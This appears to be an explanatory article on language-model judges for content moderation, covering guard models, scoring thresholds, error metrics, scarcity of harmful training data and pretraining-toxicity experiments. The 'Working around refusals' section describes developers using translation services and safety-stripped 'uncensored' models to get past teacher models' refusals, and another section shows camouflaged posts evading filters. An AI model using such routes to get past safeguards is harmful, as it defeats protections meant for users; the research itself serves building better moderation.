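# Language-model judges for content moderation: can a model flag harmful outputs without harmful training examples?

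## What does a language-model judge do, and where could harmful examples enter its making?

Content moderation means deciding whether a text breaks a set of rules. Online forums have always needed to moderate what their members post. Companies that run chatbots need to moderate both the messages people send and the model's replies, which amount to far more text than human moderators could review. Many of these companies therefore use a language-model judge, which is a language model asked to assess a text against stated criteria and return a verdict or a score. The written rules are called the policy, and a harmful example is a text labeled as breaking the policy. Developers usually train moderation tools on thousands of harmful examples, which are hard to obtain. This raises the question of whether a judge could work without them.

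*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced Meta's moderation model of that name, illustrates the task with a conversation in which a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot replies that the user should go to the zoo and steal one. The judge receives a policy with numbered categories, each describing what a message may and may not do, followed by the conversation and then an instruction about whose words to assess. It returns "safe" for the user's question and "unsafe" for the chatbot's reply, with the code for criminal planning on a second line.

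### Three designs

The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) represents a judgement as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where J is the judge, the Cs are the texts being judged and R is the result. In moderation, J normally judges one text at a time, and R is a label or a number. Designs differ in what else J takes as input and in what was used to set the line between allowed and forbidden text.

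The simplest is a general-purpose model with the policy pasted into its instructions. Triton AI, a service of the University of California San Diego, has a miniature example in its documentation. The policy is a single rule against asking for credentials or secret keys, the message asks for a production API key, and the model should answer with a 1 and the category "secrets". Whoever wants a different rule edits the text. (The model in the example is one that OpenAI tuned for applying policies, but any capable chat model accepts the same two inputs.)

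A guard model is a language model fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller labelled set) to mark prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Llama Guard, one such model, still takes a policy as input. WildGuard (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) takes only the user's prompt and the model's response. It labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal.

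Behind a one-word verdict there is a number, because a language model assigns a probability to every word it might produce next. *ShieldGemma* (2024), on Google's guard models, shows how to use it. The model answers "Yes" (a violation) or "No", and, leaving aside two adjustment constants, the score is

P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)).

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" has a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.75. An operator can then block all outputs that score above 0.5, or only those that score above 0.9.

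Small classifiers are older and need less compute. They typically take only the text as input and return a score for each category of harm. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that developers train them on thousands of safe and unsafe examples curated under a policy, and that the classifier has to learn the policy from those examples because it never receives the policy as input. Small classifiers and guard models can overlap. *GLiGuard* (2026) presents a classifier 23 to 90 times smaller than the guard models in its comparison that still accepts a list of tasks and covers harm, harm category and jailbreak strategy (the trick a prompt uses to try to get around a model's safeguards) in a single pass.

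Large services combine these designs. OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers in areas such as biology and self-harm, then passes the content they flag to a slower model that reasons from the policy.

### Judging a request and judging a response

The tiger example works only because the judge assesses the user's message and the chatbot's reply separately, which Inan and colleagues believed no earlier moderation work had done. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) gives the definitions now in use. Prompt moderation means judging whether the user's request is unsafe, and response moderation means judging whether the response is unsafe given the prompt. The two tasks therefore have different rules. In *ShieldGemma*, users may not write forbidden content or try to obtain it, while the chatbot only has to avoid producing it.

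Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026), in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, had annotators rate the severity of both the prompt and the response on a four-step scale in 1,250 exchanges with GPT-4 and GPT-5.1. The response was less harmful than the prompt in 61% of exchanges and more harmful in 3% (40 exchanges). In 32 of those 40, the annotators had marked the prompt as entirely safe, so a filter that checked only prompts would have let them through. Of those 32 responses, 29 were at the lowest harmful level. The annotators wrote the prompts to cover the whole scale, so the percentages do not describe ordinary traffic.

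Refusals need a separate label. Rao and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. A helpful answer and an indignant refusal to assist with violence are both harmless, so a judge that checks only for harm would pass both, and the developer would never learn that the chatbot had failed to help.

The judge needs to see the prompt because the meaning of a response often depends on it. "Yes, that should be enough" is harmless after a question about flour but could be lethal after a question about pills. The correct label also depends on the policy. Inan and colleagues deleted the violated categories from the policy in some harmful training examples and changed the label to "safe", so that the model would learn to apply only the rules it was given.

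Whether advice is safe can also depend on who receives it. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected health and financial advice from three leading chatbots and had a judge model score each answer on a seven-point safety scale, once for a generic user and once with a particular user's profile. For highly vulnerable users, adding the profile lowered the scores of the same answers from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). The researchers did not check the judge against human ratings, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but its direction was the same for all three chatbots and both topics. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) applies the idea to real conversations, building each profile from what the user had disclosed in earlier chats. A judge without the profile cannot tell that an answer is less safe for a particular user, and no number of harmful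 training examples would give it the missing information about that user.

Context can also mislead a judge. *Safety Reconstructed* warns against judging a response by features of the prompt that merely tend to accompany unsafe examples. A judge that has learned this shortcut will flag a good refusal as unsafe because the request was harmful.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a judge scores 100 safe items and 10 harmful ones between 0 and 1, and the operator flags every item at or above a threshold. These invented results show the effect of lowering the threshold.

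| Threshold | Harmful items flagged (of 10) | Safe items flagged (of 100) | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 | 1 | 60% | 1% | 86% |
| 0.7 | 8 | 5 | 80% | 5% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 9 | 10 | 90% | 10% | 47% |
| 0.3 | 10 | 30 | 100% | 30% | 25% |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the judge flags. The false positive rate is the share of safe items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. At a threshold of 0.7, the judge flags 13 items, 8 of which are harmful, so its precision is 8/13. Precision also depends on prevalence, the share of all items that are harmful, which is 10 in 110 here. Many papers combine precision and recall into their harmonic mean, F1, which is 0.70 at this threshold.

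AUROC measures how well the judge ranks items, without reference to any one threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful item scores higher than a random safe one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The example contains 10 × 100 = 1,000 such pairs. If two items that fall between the same thresholds count as a tie, worth half, the judge scores 963.5 out of 1,000, an AUROC of 0.96. That looks excellent, but the same judge looks much worse on FPR@95, the false positive rate when the threshold is set to catch 95% of harmful items. Catching nine of the ten harmful items is only 90%, so the threshold has to fall until the judge catches all ten, at which point it also flags 30% of the safe items.

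The third row of the table is close to what a current guard achieves on requests. In *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark comparing 18 guard models, PolyGuard-8B missed 9.58% of unsafe prompts, a recall of about 90%, and wrongly flagged 9.11% of safe ones. Responses can be much harder to judge. When Hu and colleagues used GPT-5 as a judge with a published policy, it reached a precision of 82% and a recall of 92% on the prompts, but 23% and 48% on the responses. Its accuracy on the responses was still 93%, because nearly all of them were safe, and a judge that passed everything would also have scored well. Of the 329 response errors they examined, 233 were false alarms, and 155 involved educational or explanatory text.

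### Four places where harmful text can enter

The meaning of "without harmful training examples" depends on which stage of the judge's making is in question. Harmful text can enter during pretraining, during fine-tuning, in the prompt, and in the data developers use to set thresholds and run tests.

Harmful text can first enter during pretraining, when a language model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta chose not to remove toxic material from this corpus, and suggests that unfiltered data may help with later tasks such as hate speech detection. A toxicity classifier gave about 0.2% of the English documents a score of 0.5 or more. In such a large corpus, even that small share is a lot of text, and a classifier for toxic language would miss other harmful material, such as calm instructions for making a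 weapon. None of this text is labeled as a violation, so these are not harmful examples in the strict sense. They are still harmful text, and Inan and colleagues built Llama Guard on the smallest Llama 2 model, so its base model was trained on such text. To keep it out, a developer would have to filter the corpus and train a new base model, which is far more work than leaving some items out of a fine-tuning set.

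People usually think of harmful examples as entering during fine-tuning. Llama Guard's dataset held 13,997 labelled pairs of prompt and response, three quarters of which were used for fine-tuning. Of the responses, 7,447 broke the policy. Coverage was uneven, with 4,292 responses under criminal planning and 96 under suicide and self-harm. Rao and colleagues used 86,759 training items, built on some 35,000 harmful prompts. A developer who adds no harmful examples during fine-tuning may still inherit their effects from the starting model. *ExpGuard* (2026) notes that the two Aegis-Guard models are fine-tuned versions of Llama Guard, so they began with whatever Llama Guard had learned from its harmful examples. A general chat model prompted to act as a judge has had no moderation training, but it has also seen many harmful requests in training. For the chat version of *Llama 2*, annotators wrote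 prompts intended to provoke unsafe behaviour and picked the safest of several answers, and the safety data came to about 100,000 items.

Harmful text can appear in the judge's prompt without changing the model. The prompt's policy describes what it forbids, and the developer may add a few worked examples. If none of them are harmful, the judge has only the policy's description of harmful content to work from. Inan and colleagues tried two to four examples per category, mixing unsafe ones with safe ones that looked unsafe. Llama Guard's score on OpenAI's moderation test rose from 0.847 to 0.872, measured as the area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect. Hu and colleagues added one safe and one unsafe example to their judge's prompt and found that this did not close the gap between prompts and responses.

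Harmful examples can also enter when developers choose a threshold for a judge or test the judge, which is easy to overlook because neither step trains the model in the ordinary sense. Choosing a threshold still fits the judge to data. When Inan and colleagues compared their model with Microsoft's Azure service, which returns severity levels, they tried each level as the cut-off and kept the one that gave the best average precision on the dataset. They needed labelled harmful items to make that choice, and measuring recall also requires them.

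*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) shows why a claim to use no harmful examples should specify which stage it covers. The researchers write that their detector requires no training on harmful examples. They fit it to about 40,000 safe prompts and flag whatever departs too far from them, so the claim is accurate for the fitting stage. But the detector works on numerical representations from three ready-made text encoders, which are themselves pretrained language models, and the claim does not extend to the encoders' training data. Testing also uses harmful text, in benchmarks of toxicity, hate speech and jailbreaks. The researchers did not tune thresholds to each benchmark, but they report FPR@95, which is the false positive rate at the threshold where the detector catches 95% of that benchmark's harmful items. An operator with only safe text could still set a threshold,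 for instance one that flags 5% of it, and would then know the false positive rate but could not measure recall.

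## Why are harmful examples scarce, and how do proprietary moderation filters thin them further?

An operator needs harmful examples, if only to measure a judge's recall, but very few chatbot requests are harmful. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang et al., 2022), which describes how OpenAI built its moderation model, reports that 0.04% of sampled user prompts involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats. At those rates, a team reading prompts at random would have to read about 250,000 to find 100 that involve self-harm, and nearly 590,000 to find 100 hateful threats. The figures predate ChatGPT, so today's rates may differ.

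The traffic is also private. OpenAI trained its moderation model on customers' data, after getting their consent and masking personal information. For privacy and legal reasons, it did not release the test set containing that data, and instead released a dataset of only public web and model-written text. Outside developers can copy OpenAI's categories but cannot see the customer messages it labeled with them.

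An experiment by Markov and colleagues suggests how much worse moderation models perform without real traffic to train on. The team trained one model on about 90,000 public examples, a second on the same examples plus 69,000 synthetic ones, and a third on all of these plus 60,000 labelled samples of real traffic. When tested on real traffic, the three models had areas under the precision–recall curve of 0.063, 0.086 and 0.621 for self-harm, and 0.417, 0.551 and 0.843 for hateful content. The third model also had more training data, and its extra examples came from the same source as the test. But moderation models have to handle real traffic, which looked quite different from the public datasets, largely short texts from places like Twitter and Wikipedia. Adding 100,000 unlabelled samples of real traffic also raised the first model's self-harm score from 0.063 to 0.281, using a training method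 that encourages a model to represent public and real text in the same way.

Somebody also has to read and label the material, which can be distressing. At OpenAI's data vendors, counsellors vetted the annotators and told them about the risks before they agreed to take part. The vendors also offered mental health support and let annotators stop at any time. The rarity of harmful items makes the annotators' work harder to check. When nearly every item is safe, an annotator can miss the harmful ones and still agree with an auditor on most items, just as a judge can miss them and still have high accuracy. For each category, OpenAI's auditors therefore checked ten items that annotators had labelled as violations and ten that the model rated as probable violations, rather than a random sample. For some kinds of content, the law or official secrecy prevents most developers from collecting any examples.

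### Using an early model to find rare cases

OpenAI addressed the rarity of harmful examples with active learning, in which a partly trained model helps choose the examples that people label next. The team scored a large random sample of traffic with the latest version of the moderation model, then selected items for labelling in three ways. They picked some at random, so that part of the data would still resemble ordinary traffic. They picked others with high scores, which were likely violations, and the rest with scores close to 0.5, where the model was least certain and would learn most from a human label. After annotators labelled the selection, the team retrained the model and repeated the process.

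Markov and colleagues compared active learning with random selection, running three rounds of each from the same 6,000 labelled public examples. In each round the model scored 500,000 samples of traffic, and the team chose about 2,000 to label. About 40% of the items chosen by active learning broke some rule, compared with 3.4% of those chosen at random. Active learning increased every category's share of the selection between 10-fold and 22-fold, and hateful threats increased the most, from 0.03% to 0.67%.

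That is still only about 13 threats in a batch of 2,000. Active learning makes better use of annotators' time, but it needs an enormous pool of traffic that few organisations have. It also depends on what the early model can already detect. If the model scores an unfamiliar kind of harm near zero, selecting examples by high score or by uncertainty will miss it, and only the random selection might pick it up.

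The first model also needs training examples. The team had trouble finding public datasets for self-harm and graphic violence, so they had GPT-3 write the initial examples from templates and labelled the results. A self-harm template specified details such as the narrator's age, the type of text and a word that had to appear.

### Asking a proprietary model to write the data

A developer without traffic or annotators can go further and have a stronger model, called the teacher, write the whole dataset. In *Prometheus*, an early and influential example, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) trained an open judge to replace GPT-4. They considered GPT-4 a good judge, but its workings were secret, OpenAI could change it without notice, and grading a family of models on 1,000 test items could cost over $2,000.

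Their dataset, the Feedback Collection, began with 50 scoring rubrics that the researchers wrote. Each rubric stated a criterion, such as whether a non-expert could understand the answer, and described what would earn each score from 1 to 5. They prompted GPT-4 with four of these rubrics at a time to generate new ones, until there were 1,000. GPT-4 then wrote 20 instructions for each rubric, each with a reference answer deserving a 5. For every instruction, it also wrote five responses, one for each score, with feedback explaining the score. This produced 100,000 graded responses, 20,000 at each score. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-Chat on them to write feedback first and then a score.

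In the last step, the prompt specified a score and GPT-4 wrote a response to match it, rather than grading an existing response. This lets the developer collect equal numbers of examples at each score, including bad answers, which are hard to get from good models. The method works only if the teacher model, here GPT-4, will write bad answers.

A teacher model can readily write low-scoring answers for most criteria, such as a muddled explanation of photosynthesis, but one with safety training may decline when the criterion concerns harm. The researchers mention child safety as a criterion that a user might supply. Suppose a parent asks how to keep a toddler busy in the kitchen. An answer scoring 5 would suggest a safe game, while an answer scoring 1 would have to suggest something that could injure the child.

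A developer who followed the same recipe for a moderation judge could lose harmful items at each stage:

1. **Instructions.** The teacher has to write requests that a chatbot ought to turn down. It may refuse, or it may write something milder than the developer asked for. The provider's moderation filter, an automatic check on what enters and leaves the model, may also block the developer's prompt before the model processes it.
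2. **Responses.** The teacher has to comply with the harmful request. This is exactly what its safety training discourages, and any harmful text that it does produce still has to pass the filter on the way out.
3. **Feedback and labels.** The developer has to send the harmful exchange back to the teacher for assessment, where it meets the input filter again. If no verdict comes back, the developer has a harmful text without a label and will probably drop it.

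The losses compound. If a developer asks for 1,000 harmful exchanges and loses a hypothetical 30% at each of three stages, 343 remain. Real rates would depend on the teacher model and the kind of harm. A provider's terms of use can also restrict what customers do with its model's output, including training other models on it, even when the model would generate the harmful examples.

A refusal that stays in the dataset can do more damage than one the developer discards. If developers label each response by what the prompt asked for, they can label a polite refusal as harmful, and a judge trained on enough of these will flag refusals. Markov and colleagues had a related problem with a synthetic dataset twice the size of their labelled data. They labelled the examples by what they had asked the model to write, without checking the results, and adding them made their model worse. They suspected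 noise in the synthetic data but did not name refusals as the cause.

The Prometheus paper does not show that filters removed harmful data. It does not report how many of the 100,000 responses were harmful, whether GPT-4 refused any requests, or whether a filter blocked any output, and it has no limitations section. *Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) reused the Feedback Collection for a second generation of judges, and its limitations section does not mention harmful content either.

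Both papers report results on a small, relevant test, the HHH Alignment benchmark, in which the judge has to pick the response that people marked as the better of two. The harmlessness percentages are based on 58 pairs.

| Model before training as a judge | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat 7B (Prometheus) | 47 of 58 | 49 of 58 |
| Llama-2-Chat 13B (Prometheus) | 51 of 58 | 48 of 58 |
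| Mistral-Instruct 7B (Prometheus 2) | 40 of 58 | 46 of 58 |
| Mixtral-Instruct 8x7B (Prometheus 2) | 51 of 58 | 56 of 58 |

The 13-billion-parameter Prometheus got slightly worse at harmlessness while improving on helpfulness (from 75% to 81%) and honesty (from 56% to 75%). We would expect this if GPT-4's data contained little about harm, but the difference is only three pairs, and the other three models improved. A comparison model in the first paper, Llama-2-Chat 13B trained on an existing dataset, lost far more. Its harmlessness score fell from 51 pairs to 40, even though harmlessness was one of the dataset's 12 broad criteria. Leaving harm largely to chance in the training data, meanwhile, did not reliably ruin a model's judgement of it. Llama-2-Chat had already been through extensive safety training, which may explain much of its performance. Choosing the less harmful of two answers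 is also easier than moderation, where the judge sees one answer and has to decide whether it is harmful enough to flag.

### Working around refusals

Other developers have said explicitly that refusals shaped their data. In *FanarGuard*, Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar (2025) built a moderation filter for Arabic and English that scores both safety and fit with Arab cultural norms. Their safety data came from public English datasets, which they translated into Arabic with Google Translate instead of a large language model. They explain that language models with safety training often refuse to generate or translate unsafe text, but they do not report a refusal rate.

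The substitute worked well on the whole. Three annotators checked more than 200 translated pairs and rated them 4.49 out of 5 on average. But one translation turned "euthanasia" into "medical abortion", which changes the subject of the conversation and could change its label. A conventional translation system does not refuse, but it can still change an example's meaning without anyone noticing. Such errors matter more when labels carry over automatically, as they did here. The judges scored each example in one language, and the team applied the score to its counterpart in the other.

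Fatehkia and colleagues also needed responses that conflicted with Arab cultural norms, and the models they listed for writing these responses included one with its safety training removed. They used four openly available models to help develop the scoring rubrics and score the data, and assigned each model a role that its licence allowed. Terms of use can therefore affect which models label a dataset, even when all of them are free to download.

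Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025), in *X-Guard*, took a similar approach to building a guard model covering 132 languages. They used an "uncensored" version of Llama to answer harmful prompts from two public benchmarks, and Google's translation service for the other languages. Scarcity may also have affected X-Guard's translation step, which puts each message into English before a separate model judges it. The researchers suspected that the open translation model they started from had been trained on little harmful text and might translate such text poorly, so they fine-tuned it on about a million translated examples.

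### Borrowing labels from proprietary services

A developer who already has the text can still use a proprietary model to label it. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) trained a safety classifier for pretraining text on 10,000 examples labelled by GPT-4. But only 0.2% of documents in the Llama 2 corpus are toxic, so a random sample of 10,000 from that corpus would contain about 20 toxic ones. A developer who wants more has to select them deliberately, which again requires some way of recognising harm in advance.

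OpenAI's moderation endpoint, which runs the model described by Markov and colleagues and its successors, is another source of labels. Upadhayay and Behzadan used it in a jury with general-purpose open models and Llama Guard 2. The jury relabelled about 100,000 texts, counting a text as unsafe if at least two members flagged it.

A rule like this favours recall. Suppose that a jury has five members, each of which flags 70% of harmful texts and 5% of safe ones, and that their errors are independent. Requiring two votes catches 97% of the harmful texts and wrongly flags 2.3% of the safe ones. Requiring three votes catches only 84%, but wrongly flags just 0.1%. In reality the errors are not independent. Upadhayay and Behzadan point out that two of their judges came from Meta and so reflected Meta's safety standards. They also found that the judges often gave different labels to the same text,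 which they took as a reason for using a jury. It is equally a reason to be wary of any dataset that relies on a single judge. (The jury labelled the test data as well, so X-Guard's 97.2% accuracy in English measures how well it reproduces the jury's opinion.)

Part of the disagreement comes from policy, since anyone who uses a service's labels also adopts its definition of harm. Markov and colleagues compared their model with Perspective API, a service that scores comments for toxicity and related qualities, and each did better on data labelled under its own scheme. On OpenAI's test set, OpenAI's model scored 0.74 for violence and Perspective scored 0.52. On threats in a dataset from Perspective's developers, Perspective scored 0.75 and OpenAI's model 0.61. The categories did not match exactly, and Perspective had no category for self-harm, so labelling with it could not have given a judge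 examples of self-harm.

A third-party labelling service can also shut down. According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will run until December 31, 2026, and its operators will not directly help users move to a replacement. They stopped taking requests for new access in February.

Datasets that already contain Perspective scores will remain usable, but from January researchers will no longer be able to extend or check them. Suppose a dataset counts a comment as toxic if Perspective gave it 0.8 or more. Nobody will be able to score new comments on that scale or find out whether a surprising score was a glitch. A score of 0.8 from a different classifier will not mean the same thing. Researchers could score the old comments with the new classifier and find the threshold that best reproduces the old division, but the two classifiers will still disagree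 about individual comments, probably most about borderline ones. Anyone who depends on Perspective would benefit from using it to score a varied set of texts before then, so that they can compare those scores with a replacement's.

Closing Perspective's scoring service does not erase researchers' existing copies of the datasets published by Jigsaw, the Google unit behind it. These datasets include the material for a public competition based on about two million comments from the Civil Comments platform. Services that stay open have a milder version of the problem. Kim and colleagues complained that users have no control over providers' updates to proprietary models, so two halves of a dataset labelled a year apart may follow different standards.

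### What a filter leaves behind

Suppose a developer collects 10,000 responses from a proprietary model, and 200 of them would be harmful without the provider's filter. The filter has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, so it removes 180 harmful responses and 98 safe ones, leaving 20 harmful responses among 9,722. Suppose a labeller then checks the remaining responses and recognises every harmful one, but wrongly marks 1% of the safe ones as harmful.

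| | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 200 | 20 |
| Safe responses | 9,800 | 9,702 |
| Prevalence of harm | 2% | 0.2% |
| Safe responses labelled harmful | 98 | 97 |
| Share of "harmful" labels that are correct | 67% | 17% |

The filter has removed most of the harmful texts but left nearly all the safe ones, which the labeller can still mislabel. Although the labeller is no worse in the second column than in the first, five out of six texts labelled "harmful" are now safe, so a judge trained on them would mostly learn the labeller's mistakes.

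False labels are easier to fix than missing data, since checking labels cannot recover the 180 responses that the filter removed. There are only 117 "harmful" examples, so a person could reread them in an afternoon and correct the 97 errors. OpenAI checked labels on a larger scale by splitting its training data in two, training a model on each half, and having each model score the half it had not seen. Items where the model disagreed with the label became candidates for review. If more than 30% of a sample of these candidates were mislabelled, annotators relabelled all the candidates.

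The 20 harmful responses left from the original 200 are the ones the filter missed, so they aren't a random sample. Suppose 150 of the 200 were blunt, with explicit threats or slurs, and 50 were indirect. If the filter caught 147 of the blunt responses and 33 of the indirect ones, its overall recall would still be 90%, but only 3 blunt responses and 17 indirect ones would remain. The indirect share of the harmful examples would rise from 25% to 85%, and the judge would have only three blunt examples to learn from.

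These difficult cases could be good training material if a careful person labelled them. But the labels will be useless if the developer produces them with the same model that did the filtering, at the same threshold. That model has already passed all 9,722 responses, so it will label the 20 harmful ones safe, and the new judge will learn to pass them too. A related model from the same provider may repeat many of the same mistakes.

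The harmful posts that get past a filter can be mostly camouflaged ones. For *When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) made more than 4,500 posts whose harmful meaning is clear only when the text is combined with a word hidden in the picture. In the hardest of the types that imitate real posts, people and objects in an ordinary scene, such as a family on a beach, form the word. Grok 4 recognised 6.3% of these posts as harmful, compared with 92.7% when the same wording was shown as plain black text. People who did not know there was anything to look for recognised about two thirds of the camouflaged posts. If Grok 4 filtered 100 posts of each kind, about 7 plain posts and 94 camouflaged ones would remain.

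The same study suggests how much missing examples matter. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 500 posts of each type, and its recognition of harm in the hidden-scene posts rose from 31% to 88%. Putting three worked examples in the prompt did not help the other models they tried it with. The training and test posts came from the same production process, so the gain may be smaller on camouflage that people invent themselves. The models' errors also came from their vision, which a text judge does not use. Still, the strongest models in the comparison would have passed most of these harmful posts as safe, so a developer relying on one of them for labels would have lacked most of the examples.

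The filter also wrongly flagged 98 safe responses. False alarms are usually texts that resemble violations, such as a history of a massacre or advice on recognising abuse. GPT-5 misjudged similar educational texts in the study by Hu and colleagues. A new judge needs such texts, labelled safe, to learn where the policy's boundary lies. The filter removes them along with the clearest violations, and because the developer never receives the blocked responses, they may have no way of knowing what was lost.

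## Must a model have read harmful text to recognise it?

A moderation filter can keep harmful examples out of a judge's fine-tuning data, but the base model has usually already been trained on plenty of harmful text. If the judge depends on that earlier training, a base model with a cleaner corpus may make a worse judge. To test this, researchers have to pretrain several models from scratch on different selections of text, which is expensive, so most of the models in these experiments are small.

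### Taking toxic text out

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, pretrained 1.5-billion-parameter models on different versions of two public text collections, C4 (a 2019 snapshot of the web) and the Pile (web pages, books, code, academic papers and other sources). To make the filtered versions, they scored documents for toxicity with Perspective API and removed those above a threshold. A threshold of 0.95 removed 2% of C4, while a threshold of 0.3 removed 39%. They also tried an inverse filter, which removed the 8% of C4 with the lowest toxicity scores and left a more toxic mixture.

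They then fine-tuned each model to identify toxic text, separately on each of three datasets. Social Bias Frames covers offensive stereotypes that a text implies. ToxiGen contains machine-written statements about minority groups, many of them subtly toxic. DynaHate contains hate speech that people wrote over several rounds to fool a classifier, and the researchers tested on rounds three and four. These are the AUROC scores for the C4 models, as percentages.

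| Documents kept | Share of C4 | Social Bias Frames | ToxiGen | DynaHate round 3 | DynaHate round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All but the least toxic | 92.2% | 93.2 | 91.4 | 90.0 | 85.7 |
| All | 100% | 91.2 | 91.1 | 89.0 | 84.2 |
| Toxicity up to 0.95 | 97.7% | 90.7 | 91.3 | 87.7 | 83.4 |
| Toxicity up to 0.7 | 85.8% | 90.5 | 90.5 | 86.1 | 82.8 |
| Toxicity up to 0.5 | 75.8% | 89.8 | 90.5 | 86.9 | 81.9 |
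| Toxicity up to 0.3 | 60.8% | 89.4 | 90.2 | 82.1 | 75.6 |

The model trained on the most toxic mixture scored best on every test, and the one trained on the most heavily filtered mixture scored worst. The largest drop was on the fourth round of DynaHate. Given one hateful and one harmless text, the model trained on all of C4 ranked them in the wrong order about 16% of the time, compared with about 24% for the model trained on the most heavily filtered mixture.

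Fine-tuning did not close this gap, even though every model trained for 10,000 steps on the same labelled examples, including toxic ones, with 128 examples per step. A developer who starts from a base model trained on heavily filtered data and later obtains some harmful examples may therefore still get a weaker judge than one who starts from an ordinary base model.

Most of the other differences in the table are too small to rely on. Longpre and colleagues had enough compute for only one run of each configuration, and their appendix shows how much the scores can vary, listing a model trained on all of C4 with a Social Bias Frames score of 91.2 in one place and 93.1 in another. Using the second listing as the baseline removes the inverse filter's advantage on that dataset but increases its advantage on DynaHate. The 8.6-point drop on DynaHate is much harder to attribute to chance. On the Pile,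 however, the same threshold lowered the score by only 2.8 points, from 84.1 to 81.3, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the corpus.

Performance on ToxiGen barely changed, which is odd if exposure to harmful text matters most for recognising subtle toxicity. Perhaps fine-tuning was enough because the training and test texts came from the same machine-written collection. People trying to fool a classifier write more varied text, so a model may need training on a wider range of text to detect it.

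Two other results from the same study count against the explanation that the model got worse only because the filter, which removed 39% of the corpus, left it with less varied text. When the researchers filtered C4 for quality and kept only 46% of it, the score on the fourth round of DynaHate rose from 83.5 to 86.6. Documents with high toxicity scores also tended to have high quality scores, so this filter may have increased the share of toxic text. The researchers also removed one kind of source at a time from the Pile. Removing books, 7% of the data, lowered toxicity identification by 1.3% on average, while removing code and mathematics, 19% of the data, raised it by 0.2%. Books were among the sources with the most text that Perspective scored as toxic.

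Much of that text was probably harmless. A novel with swearing and sex scenes can score above 0.3, and so can a news report that quotes a racist. Excluding such documents from training removes the abuse, but also many examples of people using offensive words without being abusive. This experiment cannot separate the effects of the two losses.

Developers filter for toxicity mainly to stop the model from writing toxic text. Filtering at the 0.3 threshold reduced the C4 model's rate of toxic continuations after harmless prompts from 41.8% to 19.8%. That benefit matters little for a judge, so Longpre and colleagues recommend the inverse filter to anyone whose goal is to identify toxicity.

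### Putting toxic text in

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, kept the amount of clean text (C4) constant and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse, in varying amounts, from 0% to 25% of the corpus. They trained Olmo-1B, a small model with a fully open design, twice on each of the six mixtures, from different random starting points. Because every model was trained on the same amount of clean text, a lack of it cannot explain the differences between them.

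They expected toxic text to help because of the way models store concepts. A model represents each text as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. A concept such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction in this space, and the further a text lies in that direction, the more toxic it is. But a model has to represent far more concepts than it has dimensions, so it cannot put them all at right angles to each other, and some end up sharing nearly the same direction.

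Li and colleagues call this crowding entanglement, and define it for a concept i as

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, taken over all other concepts j,

where vᵢ is an arrow of length 1 pointing in the concept's direction. For arrows of length 1, the product vᵢ · vⱼ is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 0 when they are at right angles and 1 when they coincide. The formula finds the concept's closest neighbour and reports how close it is. The absolute value is there because opposite directions are entangled too, since moving towards one always means moving away from the other.

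Suppose a model has to fit three concepts into a plane as lines. If the lines are evenly spaced, 60° apart, each concept has an entanglement of cos 60°, or 0.5. If two lines are only 20° apart and the third is 80° from both, the third concept has an entanglement of cos 80°, or 0.17, and the other two have cos 20°, or 0.94. If those two concepts are "toxic" and "mentions a minority group", a judge that relied on the toxic direction would flag many harmless posts for mentioning a minority group. More examples of toxic text, and of harmless text about the same groups, could help the model separate the two directions.

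The first test of this idea used a tiny model with four dimensions and 12 patterns to learn. It varied how often four of the patterns appeared in the training data. When these patterns were rare, they were more entangled than the rest. As they became more common, their entanglement fell sharply towards that of the other patterns, about 0.8. In four dimensions, 12 directions cannot all have an entanglement below 0.43, so even the common patterns were far from the ideal arrangement.

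The Olmo models got steadily better at detecting toxicity as the share of 4chan text in their training data rose. Li and colleagues measured this on ToxiGen by showing each model four worked examples and asking for a yes or no. They did no fine-tuning for this test, so the result extends the earlier one to prompted judges, which Longpre and colleagues had not tested. But they present the improvement only as a curve, without exact scores.

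The researchers also used linear probes to look for the concept of toxicity inside the models. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's internal numbers as input, and these probes predicted whether people had rated a ToxiGen text as toxic. The researchers trained a separate probe for each of the 384 attention heads, the components a model uses to combine information from different words. On average, probes were more accurate in the model with 25% 4chan text than in the model with none, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.67 to 1.18 for the difference. The paper does not state the unit, but it must be percentage points. Read as a fraction, 0.67 would be a gain of 67 points, which is impossible because a yes-or-no probe that guesses is already right about half the time.

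This is a small improvement for a model whose training corpus was one quarter 4chan. A probe's validation set held about 1,800 texts, so the typical head classified 12 to 21 more of them correctly. The average may understate the benefit, because the number of unusually accurate heads also increased and a model may rely mainly on its best heads. However, the interval comes from comparing two models, so it seems to reflect variation among heads, not the variation between training runs that makes Longpre and colleagues' smaller differences hard to interpret.

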